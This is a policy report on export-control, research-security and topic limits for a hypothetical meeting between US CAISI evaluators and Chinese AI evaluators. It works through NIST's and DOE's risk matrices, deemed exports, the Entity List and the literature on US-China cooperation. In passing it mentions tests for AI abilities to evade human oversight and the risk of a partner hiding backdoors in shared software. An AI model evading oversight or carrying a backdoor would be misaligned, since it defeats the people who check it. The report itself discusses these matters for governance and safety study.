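To help reviewers judge risk consistently, the 2025 revision added a Research Security Risk Determination Matrix. Its main indicators are below.

| Category | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Basic research; few military uses, or well-protected ones; no export controls | Military uses further off; significant commercial value; possible export controls | Military uses close; a field that hostile actors target; export controls already apply |
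| Organization | No involvement by a country or entity of concern; strong protection of technology | Past ties to an entity of concern; some foreign ownership; incomplete protection | Current ties to an entity of concern; substantial foreign ownership; past export-control violations |
| Individual | No malign talent program; no conflicts of interest; a verified record | Past membership of such a program; past ties to universities or military bodies in a country of concern; incomplete information | Current membership or ties; deception, or failure to disclose |

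Reviewers rate each category separately, and the highest rating becomes the initial overall determination. In one of the framework's examples, a project that rates medium for technology and organization but high for individuals is high overall. Reviewers then consider other factors.

NIST's risk matrix does not use a numerical score. Strouse and colleagues cite the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and they fear that reviewers would focus on the score and neglect the facts. Reviews are less consistent without a score, and they accept that reviewers with different experience will reach different results. The matrix leaves plenty of room for this. For example, it lists documented cybersecurity breaches under both medium and high risk.

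A low rating means that the benefits clearly outweigh the risk. A medium rating means that available precautions can make the risk acceptable. A high rating means that someone is targeting the information and that precautions may not be enough, but it does not automatically lead to refusal. Reviewers cannot rate anything as risk-free. Precautions can lower the initial rating by at most one level, unless they completely remove the cause of the risk.

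### Rating a meeting with Chinese evaluators

NIST has not published a rating for a meeting like this one, and the framework advises teams to restrict access to their determinations. The ratings below are this report's own, made using the matrix, and a NIST reviewer might disagree with some of them.

Suppose the Chinese delegation includes the Shanghai engineer, a Tsinghua professor and a researcher from an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAISI wants to discuss some of its own unpublished test methods. The agenda contains no company data, and export-control staff have confirmed that nothing on it needs a licence.

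| Indicator | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: maturity and military use | Evaluators already use these methods, some of which measure help with cyberattacks or weapons | High |
| Technology: interest to rivals | Strouse and colleagues name AI as a field that rival governments target | High |
| Technology: export controls | No licence needed | Low |
| Organization: foreign ties | The ministry's institute is part of the Chinese state | High |
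| Organization: protection of information | CAISI cannot easily verify it | Medium |
| Individual: talent programs | No sign of membership | Low |
| Individual: affiliations | The professor works at a university in a country of concern | High |
| Individual: disclosure | The delegates have provided full CVs, but NIST cannot confirm every entry | Medium |

The meeting is therefore high risk on the first determination, and any one of the four high ratings would have been enough. If the team imposed good provisos, it could reduce the rating to medium, but no lower, and concur.

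Some of this result comes from how the matrix is built. It seems designed mainly for American companies or universities that may have foreign ties, where substantial foreign ownership is informative. A foreign institute meets this indicator by definition, so a literal reader would have to rate Britain's AI Security Institute high as well. The ratings for organizations here therefore count only ties to a country of concern.

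The organizers could try to improve the rating by changing the meeting.

| Version of the meeting | Technology | Organization | Individual | First rating | Lowest rating with provisos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, as planned | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Multinational, with the same topics and Chinese delegates | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Published material only | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
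| Chinese delegates with only past university ties | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| All three changes together | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Published material only, with no participants from countries of concern | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low |

The matrix has no row for a multinational format, so reviewers consider it later, when they weigh other factors. At that stage, it removes one of the framework's clearest warning signs. Restricting the meeting to published material lowers the technology rating, since the Chinese evaluators could read the same methods at home. A strict reviewer might still give the technology a high rating, reasoning that rivals target AI as a field.

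Choosing different delegates has a limited effect. Leaving out the professor could lower the individual rating to medium, if the others had no current ties to Chinese universities or military bodies. But they would still represent Chinese organizations, some of which are part of the state. The meeting's starting rating would be medium only if it excluded Chinese institutions, which would defeat its purpose.

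A carefully planned meeting with Chinese evaluators gets the same overall rating as a careless one. Precautions still matter because, when the rating is high, the organizers must show that the precautions would work and that the meeting is worth the remaining risk. Under the framework, reviewers should consider the benefit to NIST's mission, not to the individual scientist's career. CAISI would have to name something specific it expected to learn, such as how Chinese laboratories test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. A skeptical counterintelligence officer would probably not accept "building trust" as a sufficient benefit.

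### Foreign researchers at NIST in 2026

Early in 2026, supervisors at NIST began telling foreign scientists that the agency would limit how long they could stay. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported that, as sources inside the agency understood the plan, foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two-year agreements with a possible one-year extension. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve each agreement personally.

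NIST would also review researchers already working there, in stages by country. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), scientists heard that reviews would start in late March with "high-risk" countries, including China. Medium-risk countries would follow in the fall, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom by the end of the year. Time already spent at NIST would count toward the limit. Researchers estimated that several hundred people at its two main campuses were not US citizens. Graduate students stood to lose the most because a doctorate often takes five years or more.

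On February 17, NIST told journalists that the new criteria were not final and were consistent with NSPM-33 and its own research security framework (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). The criteria follow the framework only loosely. The framework calls for closer scrutiny of researchers from countries of concern, but it describes case-by-case decisions and yearly reviews and sets no three-year limit.

In a February 19 letter to Burkhardt, two Democrats on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, complained that the rollout had been "cloaked in secrecy" and argued that the limit would prevent any foreign student from completing a doctorate at NIST (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing by February 25 and did not get one. At a Senate hearing on March 5, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Arvind Raman, the nominee for NIST director, about reports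 that the agency had tried to expel more than 500 foreign researchers. Raman replied that he knew of no such policy. He promised both access to the best talent and appropriate safeguards.

The next day, Burkhardt sent researchers their first written message on the subject. He denied that NIST had an explicit ban on researchers from any country or a mandatory limit on their stay. He added that NIST was reviewing its research security protocols, which left room for new restrictions. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that group leaders had told foreign researchers that the March 31 review date no longer applied. But NIST had not restored the original end dates of agreements it had already shortened, and some researchers were leaving anyway.

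The Senate confirmed Raman on May 18 (WBIW, *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology*, 2026). As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published the results of its review, so the 2021 order and the 2025 framework remain the public rules. Other agencies face pressure both to tighten and to loosen their rules. Quaggin reported in July that the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had replaced case-by-case approval with a ban on work with restricted entities and their employees (*US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, 2026). By December the foundation had dropped some of its most disputed proposals on grants, but research groups were still pressing it to loosen its limits on international collaboration (McKenzie, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration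 Restrictions*, 2026).

The dispute at NIST concerned researchers who stay for months or years, so it did not change the rules for a two-day visitor. But it showed that managers can apply unpublished criteria. An organizer who followed every written rule in February could still have been refused, so CAISI would be wise to get its leadership's agreement before inviting anyone from China.

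## When does a conversation count as an export?

The access rules at Berkeley and Gaithersburg determine whether a Chinese evaluator may enter. Export law limits what an American may then show or tell the evaluator, even if every official has approved the visit. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The State Department separately controls military items, and the Energy Department controls technology for producing nuclear materials such as enriched uranium.

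### Showing and telling

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, anyone who releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country, even though nothing has crossed a border. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* justifies the rule on the grounds that working side by side is the most effective way to pass on technical know-how.

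The regulations use "technology" in a narrow sense, to mean information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or in some cases to install, maintain or repair it. Information outside this definition is not subject to the regulations. If an American evaluator mentions that a model scored 62 percent on a test, the visitor learns how good the model is but not how to build or run anything, so the score is probably not technology. An explanation of how the evaluators got the model to perform at its best is more likely to count, because a developer could use it to improve another model.

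The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which a computer runs. An evaluator in Gaithersburg can therefore run a program in front of a visitor without making a deemed export of its code, as long as the screen does not reveal the source code or controlled know-how.

A release can occur through inspection, visual or otherwise, that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or through an oral or written exchange. Answering a question over coffee can therefore be a release. The visitor does not have to copy anything or take it away. Giving someone a password requires the same permission as giving them the controlled files if the giver knows that the password will lead to an unauthorized release.

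However, an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals controlled information. BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough, and that potential access alone is not a release. A visitor who walks past code on a screen has probably received nothing, but one who reads it for ten minutes may have. Laboratories tend to be more cautious than the law requires. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Foreign Visitors* treats technology as released once it is available for a foreign national to inspect, and requires escorts to make sure that no controlled data or equipment is present when visitors are in the area. This is sensible because it is hard to prove afterwards how much a visitor took in.

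### Whose country counts

Export law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace. The Energy Department's access order also considers birthplace, so the two can classify the same guest differently.

| Guest | Energy Department access order | Deemed-export rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen living in Shanghai | Country of risk | China |
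| Canadian citizen born in Chengdu | Country of risk | Canada |
| German citizen employed by a Beijing institute | Country of risk | Germany, though the employer may still matter |
| Chinese citizen who has since gained permanent residency in Britain | Country of risk | Britain |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | Country of risk | Exempt |

Refugees and people granted asylum in the United States are exempt too. If someone's status is unclear, BIS will look at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more closely connected to.

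A deemed export does not always need a licence. For technology on the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of controlled items, a US organization needs a licence to transfer it to a foreign national in the United States if sending it to that person's home country would require one, unless a licence exception applies. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are known as "EAR99". Most EAR99 technology can go to a Chinese citizen without a licence, but certain recipients and uses do require one.

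### The same talk abroad

If the Americans explain controlled technology in Beijing, they make an ordinary export to China. Explaining it to Beijing by video from Maryland is the same, because the information leaves the country. If they meet in Geneva, taking the information to Switzerland is an export, and sharing it with a Chinese citizen there is a "deemed reexport" to China. The licence question is therefore much the same in all these places. Holding the meeting in a neutral country avoids the Energy Department's visitor checks, but export law still applies.

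Travel can make the rules stricter. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, but an ordinary export includes any item that someone sends or takes out of the country. An evaluator could therefore run a program for a foreign visitor in Gaithersburg without exporting it, but would export it by taking it to Geneva on a laptop.

BIS does not treat carrying unclassified software or technology abroad as an export if end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo, so a laptop taken to Beijing would probably fail the second condition. The exemption also no longer applies once the evaluator opens the file for a foreign colleague.

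### Published work and fundamental research

The regulations do not cover published technology and software. To count as published, they must be available to the public without restrictions on sharing them further, for example in a library, on a public website or at a conference that the interested public can attend. Presenting something at a closed workshop for ten people does not count as publishing it. The regulations still apply to some encryption software, and to computer files that machines can use directly to make guns, even when these are published.

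BIS also treats an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when its author submits it to coauthors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, including foreign ones, intending to make it public if it is accepted. An American evaluator could therefore send a draft paper on test methods to a Chinese coauthor without a licence. At an Energy Department laboratory, sharing a draft with that intention would not be enough to avoid an access request, because the department wants a recorded step towards publication.

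The revised definitions that BIS proposed in 2015 counted posting on the internet as publication. One commenter called this a "loophole", and another warned of deliberate abuse, but BIS kept the rule. A company or agency that puts its test software online therefore removes that software from these controls, although other laws deal with people who post what they do not own.

The exclusion for fundamental research extends to unpublished work. Technology or software that arises from fundamental research is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Scientists at federal agencies can still use the exclusion when their agency reviews papers before release, so CAISI's ordinary clearance process would not by itself bring its research under export control.

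The exclusion has limits. It covers what comes out of the research but not controlled material that goes in, so a company's controlled software stays controlled even when CAISI uses it in a publishable study. It covers technology and software but not equipment. It also ends when researchers decide to keep a result private. Evaluators have good reason to keep test questions private, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to answer them, but doing so brings the test back under the regulations.

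NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open research, does not override these limits. A commenter on the proposed definitions argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded. BIS disagreed in its 2016 final rule, saying the government could also control unclassified technology.

A less familiar exclusion may suit this meeting better. Since 2024, the regulations have not covered technology and software released for work on a standard that the participants intend to publish, provided the items are EAR99 or are on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons. Some cryptographic items also qualify. Standards work includes writing and revising rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, and procedures for checking whether products meet them. If the ten evaluators were actually drafting a public standard for measuring uplift, and had not merely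 put standards on the agenda, the Americans could share unpublished but uncontrolled methods for that purpose.

### Pressure on the research exclusion

*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes signs that Washington may narrow the protection for fundamental research. House committee reports have described university partnerships as routes by which American know-how reaches the Chinese military. In January 2026 the Defense Department's research arm announced stronger security measures for fundamental research. A bill introduced in both chambers in September 2025 would bar federal money for fundamental research conducted with certain foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that does research supporting national defense.

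Another proposal would have required universities doing Pentagon-funded research on export-controlled items to track the researchers after they left and report any later work for designated foreign organizations. Congress left it out of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026.

These measures mostly work through funding conditions and reporting duties. In April 2026 the exclusion in the export regulations still had its 2016 wording. For now, the more likely danger is that a scientist shares research that export law doesn't restrict but a grant or an agency's policy does. Mayer Brown expects the two kinds of rules to keep converging.

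### AI models and tests in late 2026

For most of the past two years, it was unclear whether the United States controlled the export of AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations to anywhere in the world, unless the weights were publicly available.

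The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new restrictions in the same document apply to advanced chips, including those in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and do not restrict technical conversations.

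So the control list no longer has a specific entry for weights. Openly released weights count as published, so they fall outside the regulations. Unpublished weights in the United States remain subject to them, most naturally as EAR99. If so, an American company could send such weights to an ordinary Chinese recipient without a licence, though it would have strong commercial reasons not to. The position may change again. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argued that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

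The control list does not appear to have an entry for AI evaluation software. A program that sends questions to a model and records the answers is therefore probably EAR99, and so is general know-how about designing tests. But the list controls information by its content. According to BIS, technology required for a controlled product remains controlled even when someone applies it to a less sensitive one. If the answer key for a biology test contains unpublished instructions for producing a controlled pathogen, those instructions remain controlled when they are used in an AI test. Cyber tests can raise the same problem, since the list covers some tools for breaking encryption and for creating or delivering software that breaks into computers.

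An evaluation suite (a collection of tests) may need several classifications. The program that runs the tests could be uncontrolled while one of the answer keys needs a licence for China. If CAISI is unsure, it could ask BIS for a formal classification or an advisory opinion. It should ideally do this before inviting anyone, so that evaluators don't have to guess during a meeting.

### The Entity List

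The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a licence. Depending on the entry, this can include technology that would not otherwise need one. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen on sabbatical from a listed organization who joins an American company's training program. The company plans to discuss proprietary technology that normally needs no licence for India. The company still needs a licence because the participant works for the listed organization, so the release counts as a transfer to that employer. For someone who has left a listed organization, only the ordinary rules for the person's country apply.

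The Entity List can apply to unpublished technology that is otherwise uncontrolled. It does not apply to published material, the results of fundamental research that the authors intend to publish, or qualifying standards work, because none of these is subject to the regulations. It also does not forbid meeting with a listed organization's staff.

At least one of the likely Chinese participants is on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, in March 2025, two months after adding Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. A delegate from the academy could discuss published benchmarks with the Americans, but the Americans could need a licence to explain an unpublished CAISI method to that delegate, even if the method is EAR99. The same problem would arise with a Tsinghua professor who also holds a post at the academy, and with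 written material sent to CnAISDA for distribution to all its members.

Organizers have to check each delegate's employer by name against the current list, because the department adds and removes organizations. They may also need to check who owns a company. A September 2025 rule extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS suspended that extension two months later, until November 9, 2026. LBNL's *Foreign Visitors* tells Berkeley Lab divisions to screen all visitors against export-control watchlists before inviting them.

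### The technology control plan

A technology control plan is a written plan for keeping controlled items and information from people not authorized to receive them. BIS expects one with an application for a deemed-export licence. Strouse and colleagues recommend such plans more widely, and their framework includes a template. The right-hand column below shows the template completed for the two-day meeting.

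| Part | What the template asks for | Possible entry for this meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The project or locations, a responsible person and a deputy, funding, and agreements that impose restrictions | Two meeting rooms for two days; CAISI's agreements with AI companies |
| Controlled items | A technical description, with classifications, licence requirements and exceptions | Each part of the test suite, including the answer keys |
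| Physical security | A floor plan, locks, badges and protection of the surrounding area | Clean whiteboards; locked offices nearby |
| Information security | The computer setup, passwords, encryption, and a way to end access | A laptop without source code or answer keys |
| Restricted conversations | How staff will keep controlled discussions away from unauthorized people | Agreed topics; no shop talk about other projects in the corridor |
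| Physical items | Marking and locked storage for equipment, notebooks and papers | Printed test questions stay in a cabinet |
| Training | Any special export-control training | A briefing with examples of questions to decline |
| Records | Special rules for keeping or disposing of material | Copies of every slide and file shown |

The principal investigator, a supervisor and the export control officer all sign the plan and agree to keep a list of which foreign persons may and may not receive the controlled technology. Each authorized person, American or foreign, must learn the plan's conditions and agree to them before any of the technology is released. Strouse and colleagues also want export-control staff to visit where a foreign national will work and to carry out audits.

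BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. NIST's template has no separate headings for screening or self-evaluation, so CAISI would have to add them if it used the template in a licence application.

The plan does not replace the licence. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application, so releasing controlled technology to all five Chinese evaluators would take five applications. Each must include a résumé without unexplained gaps, any military service, and a precise account of what the person will do with the technology ("for research purposes" is too vague). BIS's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorized uses or users and the applicant accepts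 the licence conditions. Under one standard condition, the foreign person promises in writing not to pass the technology on without obtaining any authorization the regulations require. The guidelines are mainly for employers, but they also mention temporary authorizations for visits.

A plan is good at controlling objects in a meeting room. If the source code is not on the laptop, nobody can open it by mistake. The plan also forces someone to decide, before the visitors arrive, which parts of a test suite they may see. It can give a nervous scientist a simple reason to decline a question.

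A technology control plan is much weaker once people start talking, because evaluators carry controlled methods in their heads. A visitor's written promise is also hard to enforce in Shanghai, and the plan doesn't stop lawful elicitation. Export rules may permit each answer a visitor gets, so an agency worried about what the answers reveal together needs topic limits stricter than export law.

### One laptop and one visitor

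Suppose that a CAISI evaluator in Gaithersburg opens a laptop and shows the engineer from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory some unpublished software for testing whether models can find flaws in computer programs. The evaluator first runs the software, then opens the source code to explain how the scoring works. The export control officer would need to answer these questions, preferably the week before:

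1. **Is the software subject to the regulations?** If it comes from fundamental research and CAISI intends to publish it, it is not, and the export question ends there. Suppose instead that CAISI is keeping the software private so that developers cannot train on the tests. It is then subject to the regulations.
2. **Is it on the control list?** A program that only gives a model some sample code and scores the answer is probably EAR99. A working tool for breaking into computers may not be, even if the evaluators wrote it solely to test models.
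3. **Has the evaluator released anything?** Running the program uses object code, so this part is probably not a deemed export if the screen shows only tasks and scores. Once the engineer reads the source code and hears the explanation, there is a release.
4. **To which country?** The engineer is a Chinese citizen with no later citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere, so the answer is China. With a US green card, the engineer would be outside the deemed-export rule.
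5. **Does China need a licence for this classification?** For EAR99 software, generally not. If the software contains a controlled tool, the officer has to check the entry's rules for China and any licence exceptions.
6. **Is the employer on the Entity List?** If the laboratory is not listed, the engineer can see the code without a licence on this ground. A colleague from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence looking at the same screen could need one.
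7. **Does CAISI know of a prohibited use?** The regulations also restrict Americans' support for certain weapons programs and military-intelligence users. If the evaluator knows that the engineer wants the software for such a user, the EAR99 classification does not settle the matter.

If the software is EAR99, the laboratory is not listed and there is no prohibited use, the evaluator can lawfully show the engineer the source code without a licence. The academy's researcher should leave before the evaluator opens the code, unless CAISI has a licence for that person. If a company wrote part of the software under a confidentiality agreement, CAISI would also need the company's consent, whatever the export control officer decides.

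## Which unclassified subjects may be discussed, and where does AI evaluation fall?

Export law governs whether an American may show the engineer a particular piece of software. But most of what people say over two days isn't about a particular item, so agencies also limit meetings by subject. They keep lists of restricted subjects, review talks and papers before release, and fix the agenda in advance.

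### Sensitive subjects

The Energy Department has extra rules for what it calls sensitive subjects. According to Berkeley Lab, an unclassified subject is sensitive if it belongs to any of three groups:

- subjects that federal export controls cover
- research areas that the current Science and Technology Risk Matrix restricts
- certain controlled unclassified information, namely details of critical energy infrastructure, some nuclear information, and weaknesses in information systems

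The definition can change. Under the Department of Energy's access order, the Under Secretary for Science maintains it with the agreement of the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, and a working group reviews it every year. An organizer who plans a meeting months ahead should therefore check the definition again shortly before the meeting.

None of the three groups mentions AI evaluation, but an evaluation's contents can place it in one of them. A biology answer key with export-controlled instructions belongs to the first group. The third group could cover a cyber test that uses real software. If a model being tested finds a flaw in a program that Berkeley runs, a description of that flaw is probably information about a weakness in a system until someone repairs it, even though the evaluator only wanted to score the model. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using a practice program with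 a planted flaw.

### The Science and Technology Risk Matrix

The second group depends on the Department of Energy's *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), whose current version took effect in April. The matrix covers quantum information science, high-performance computing, AI, batteries, bioscience and particle accelerators, and assigns each topic a color. It applies only to dealings with countries of risk and their nationals.

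| Color | Meaning | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No sensitivity for US economic or international competitiveness | Applies its existing controls |
| Yellow | Could become red, or calls for extra vigilance | Monitors the work; may write an access plan and coach staff on dealing with people from countries of risk |
| Red | Could significantly harm critical national interests if a country of risk got it without vetting and approval | Writes an access plan; requests from nationals of countries of risk go to enhanced review |

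Only red topics are restricted, so only they count as sensitive. A topic is rated red for what the technology can already do, not for what its developers hope to achieve. Early research is usually green or yellow.

The public version lists only green and yellow topics, although reviewers must also consult the red ones. If a topic is missing from the tables, an outsider cannot tell whether it is red or unrated. A host at Berkeley would have to ask the laboratory's reviewers.

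The AI tables cover fundamental technology, data and models. Basic AI research that scientists ordinarily publish is green. The department counts work on safety, interpreting models, and attacking and defending them as fundamental. Research can become yellow if it uses yellow data or is likely to make AI much cheaper or faster in a yellow field. The AI tables have no entry for evaluation. When AI is used in a particular field, reviewers must use that field's table instead.

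The bioscience table does cover AI evaluation, and its keywords include "capability uplift" and "AI risk evaluation frameworks".

| Green | Yellow |
|---|---|
| Scientific benchmarks (standard tests) of AI capabilities | Benchmarks related to risk |
| AI systems that automatically grade capability tests | AI systems that automatically grade risk tests |
| No matching entry | Safeguards against misuse of AI in the context of national security |

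This distinction is hard to apply because the same test of whether a model can plan a laboratory experiment could be a scientific benchmark for someone who wants to help researchers and a risk benchmark for someone worried about an attacker. The ten evaluators want to measure uplift in order to judge danger, so a reviewer would probably rate the biological part of their agenda yellow. A shared standard for such tests could also be yellow, because standards for yellow fields are yellow in the AI tables.

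If the meeting is rated yellow, Berkeley could coach its staff and then host it under the ordinary procedure, without enhanced review. Cyber tests are harder to place because cybersecurity is not one of the six fields. The Department of Energy's *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022) had a separate table for AI in national security, but the current version does not.

A green rating is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the matrix is mainly meant to protect American economic advantage, and the department deliberately left security concerns such as dual-use technology out of the AI section. A counterintelligence officer could accept that a topic is green and still object to discussing it. CAISI has to use the matrix only if an Energy Department laboratory takes part.

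### Talks, papers and agendas

Before releasing scientific material, Energy Department laboratories review it for problems with nonproliferation, national security, export control, intellectual property and personal privacy. If the subject is red, staff mark the manuscript as controlled unclassified information and notify the office that paid for the work before they publish. They remove the marking once reviewers approve the release, since the department intends the restriction to be temporary.

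Approved slides are among the safest things to bring to a meeting because someone has already checked every line. Questions after the talk are riskier because nobody can review an answer before the speaker gives it, but speakers can prepare answers to the questions a well-informed guest is most likely to ask.

Strouse and colleagues recommend beginning with operations security, in which an organization first identifies what it knows that a rival lacks and wants. CAISI could plan an agenda this way by listing the information that must not get out, such as scores for unreleased models, and then removing or narrowing any item likely to lead discussion toward it.

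"Measuring uplift" is too broad a subject because it could lead to anything from textbook statistics to the contents of a weapons test. "How many people does an uplift study need?" is much safer. Suppose 20 percent of people succeed at a task without a model, and researchers want to detect a rise to 30 percent with one. By the standard formula, they need roughly 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Both sides can discuss that calculation, and what to do when researchers can recruit only 50, without mentioning a real model.

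Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects suited to informal US-Chinese dialogues, which experts attend without representing their governments. They asked whether discussing a topic would spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI, or reveal how capable a country's AI already is. Their lower-risk list includes rules for rigorous evaluations, lessons from testing models before release, and even technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI system evade human oversight. They were more cautious about the details of how a developer checks its models for misuse risks, because these could reveal how it built them. The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* instead looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents, and sets aside topics that either side would find too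 sensitive.

Both lists are useful starting points, but neither guarantees a safe conversation. Guest and Williams considered only leaks that come from the topics themselves, not the chance that attending a dialogue makes participants easier targets for spies.

### The aggregation problem

Limits on individual subjects also do little about the aggregation problem, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive together. The Department of Energy uses airport security as an example. Research on X-ray scanners and the software that analyzes their images is mostly open, but the exact settings at a checkpoint are secret. Reviewers should make the same distinction for AI. A paper on one way to attack or defend a model is most likely green. A combination of known methods in a security system that someone may deploy or sell should be yellow or red, depending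 on how much it reveals about what the system can do.

Evaluators can produce the same effect in conversation. Suppose one American says her team replaced its cyber tasks in April because they had become too easy. A second mentions his team usually tests models about two months before release. A third complains that a single company took up most of the team's time that spring. None of them names a model or gives a score. A guest who hears all three can guess which company had a model in April that was much better at cyberattacks, and can infer that the company would probably release it in June.

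Participants can also reveal information through the questions they ask and the topics they stress. Guest and Williams point out that if some participants keep stressing biological weapons designed with AI, the others may conclude that AI has recently become better at designing them. They may draw a similar conclusion from news that a company has started red teaming for a particular danger (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) or has suddenly increased its precautions. A question about one odd failure of a Chinese model might show that CAISI's tests had found it.

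Such conclusions can do harm even if they are wrong. Guest and Williams think countries may race hardest when they overestimate each other's AI. They are unsure whether revealing more would make overestimates less common, and the formal models they cite give conflicting results on whether openness makes a race safer.

Refusing to answer a question can reveal as much as answering it. If an American talks freely about nine kinds of risk but refuses to discuss a tenth, the guests will wonder why. It is better to decide in advance which categories are closed and decline all questions about them, whether or not there is anything to hide. Participants can also submit their main questions in writing before the meeting, so that someone can check what the questions reveal together.

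### What Bucknall and colleagues found

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most detailed analysis of which AI safety subjects rivals could work on together. The 22 researchers, many of them at Oxford, considered four risks. Joint work might make AI more dangerous worldwide or help the rival catch up. It might also expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

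They rated four areas of work against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
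| Evaluations: tests of what AI systems can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, but it does not advise against cooperating on any of the four.

Evaluations did worse for two main reasons. The first is capability elicitation, which means getting the most out of an AI model. Evaluators need it because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability, but developers want it too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and was later added to some models' standing instructions. The second reason is that tests of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks can contain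 a lot of specialist knowledge that partners could pick up.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation, so a riskier area could still be more worthwhile. A security officer might object that nothing in the table is rated above moderate risk, and argue that the contents of a biological test deserve a higher rating.

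Risk also varies within the broad categories, which matters for the ten evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in research on the theory of evaluation or in joint work on tests of whether a model produces false or biased content. They also think that general software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, is unlikely to reveal secrets. If the evaluators wrote a common procedure for running and reporting tests, instead of exchanging the tests, their work would arguably fall under protocols, the safest area in the table, rather than evaluations. Drafting a public standard could also bring them within the export exclusion for standards work. However, governments and companies sometimes use standards to favor their own products.

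### Newer proposals

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bucknall and colleagues and is slightly more favorable to evaluations. It lists certain risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, among the areas where competitors could all benefit from cooperating, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further, proposing shared rules for classifying risks and reporting results, jointly developed benchmarks, and joint red teaming under controlled conditions. The partners would start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and might eventually accept each other's results. This order makes sense because a government has little reason to trust a foreign test result if it doesn't know how the evaluators work. But the proposal also includes joint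 evaluations of risks to critical infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such research may require a country to describe its infrastructure in detail to a rival, so it would be a poor choice for a first meeting.

What is safe to discuss also conflicts with what governments most need to discuss. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 experts before the September 2026 summit to rate 12 topics for official talks by feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials who had worked on China, and six took part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. The highest-rated topics overall were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The poll is small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. Still, the result is plausible, because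 neither government wants a terrorist group to get help from an AI model.
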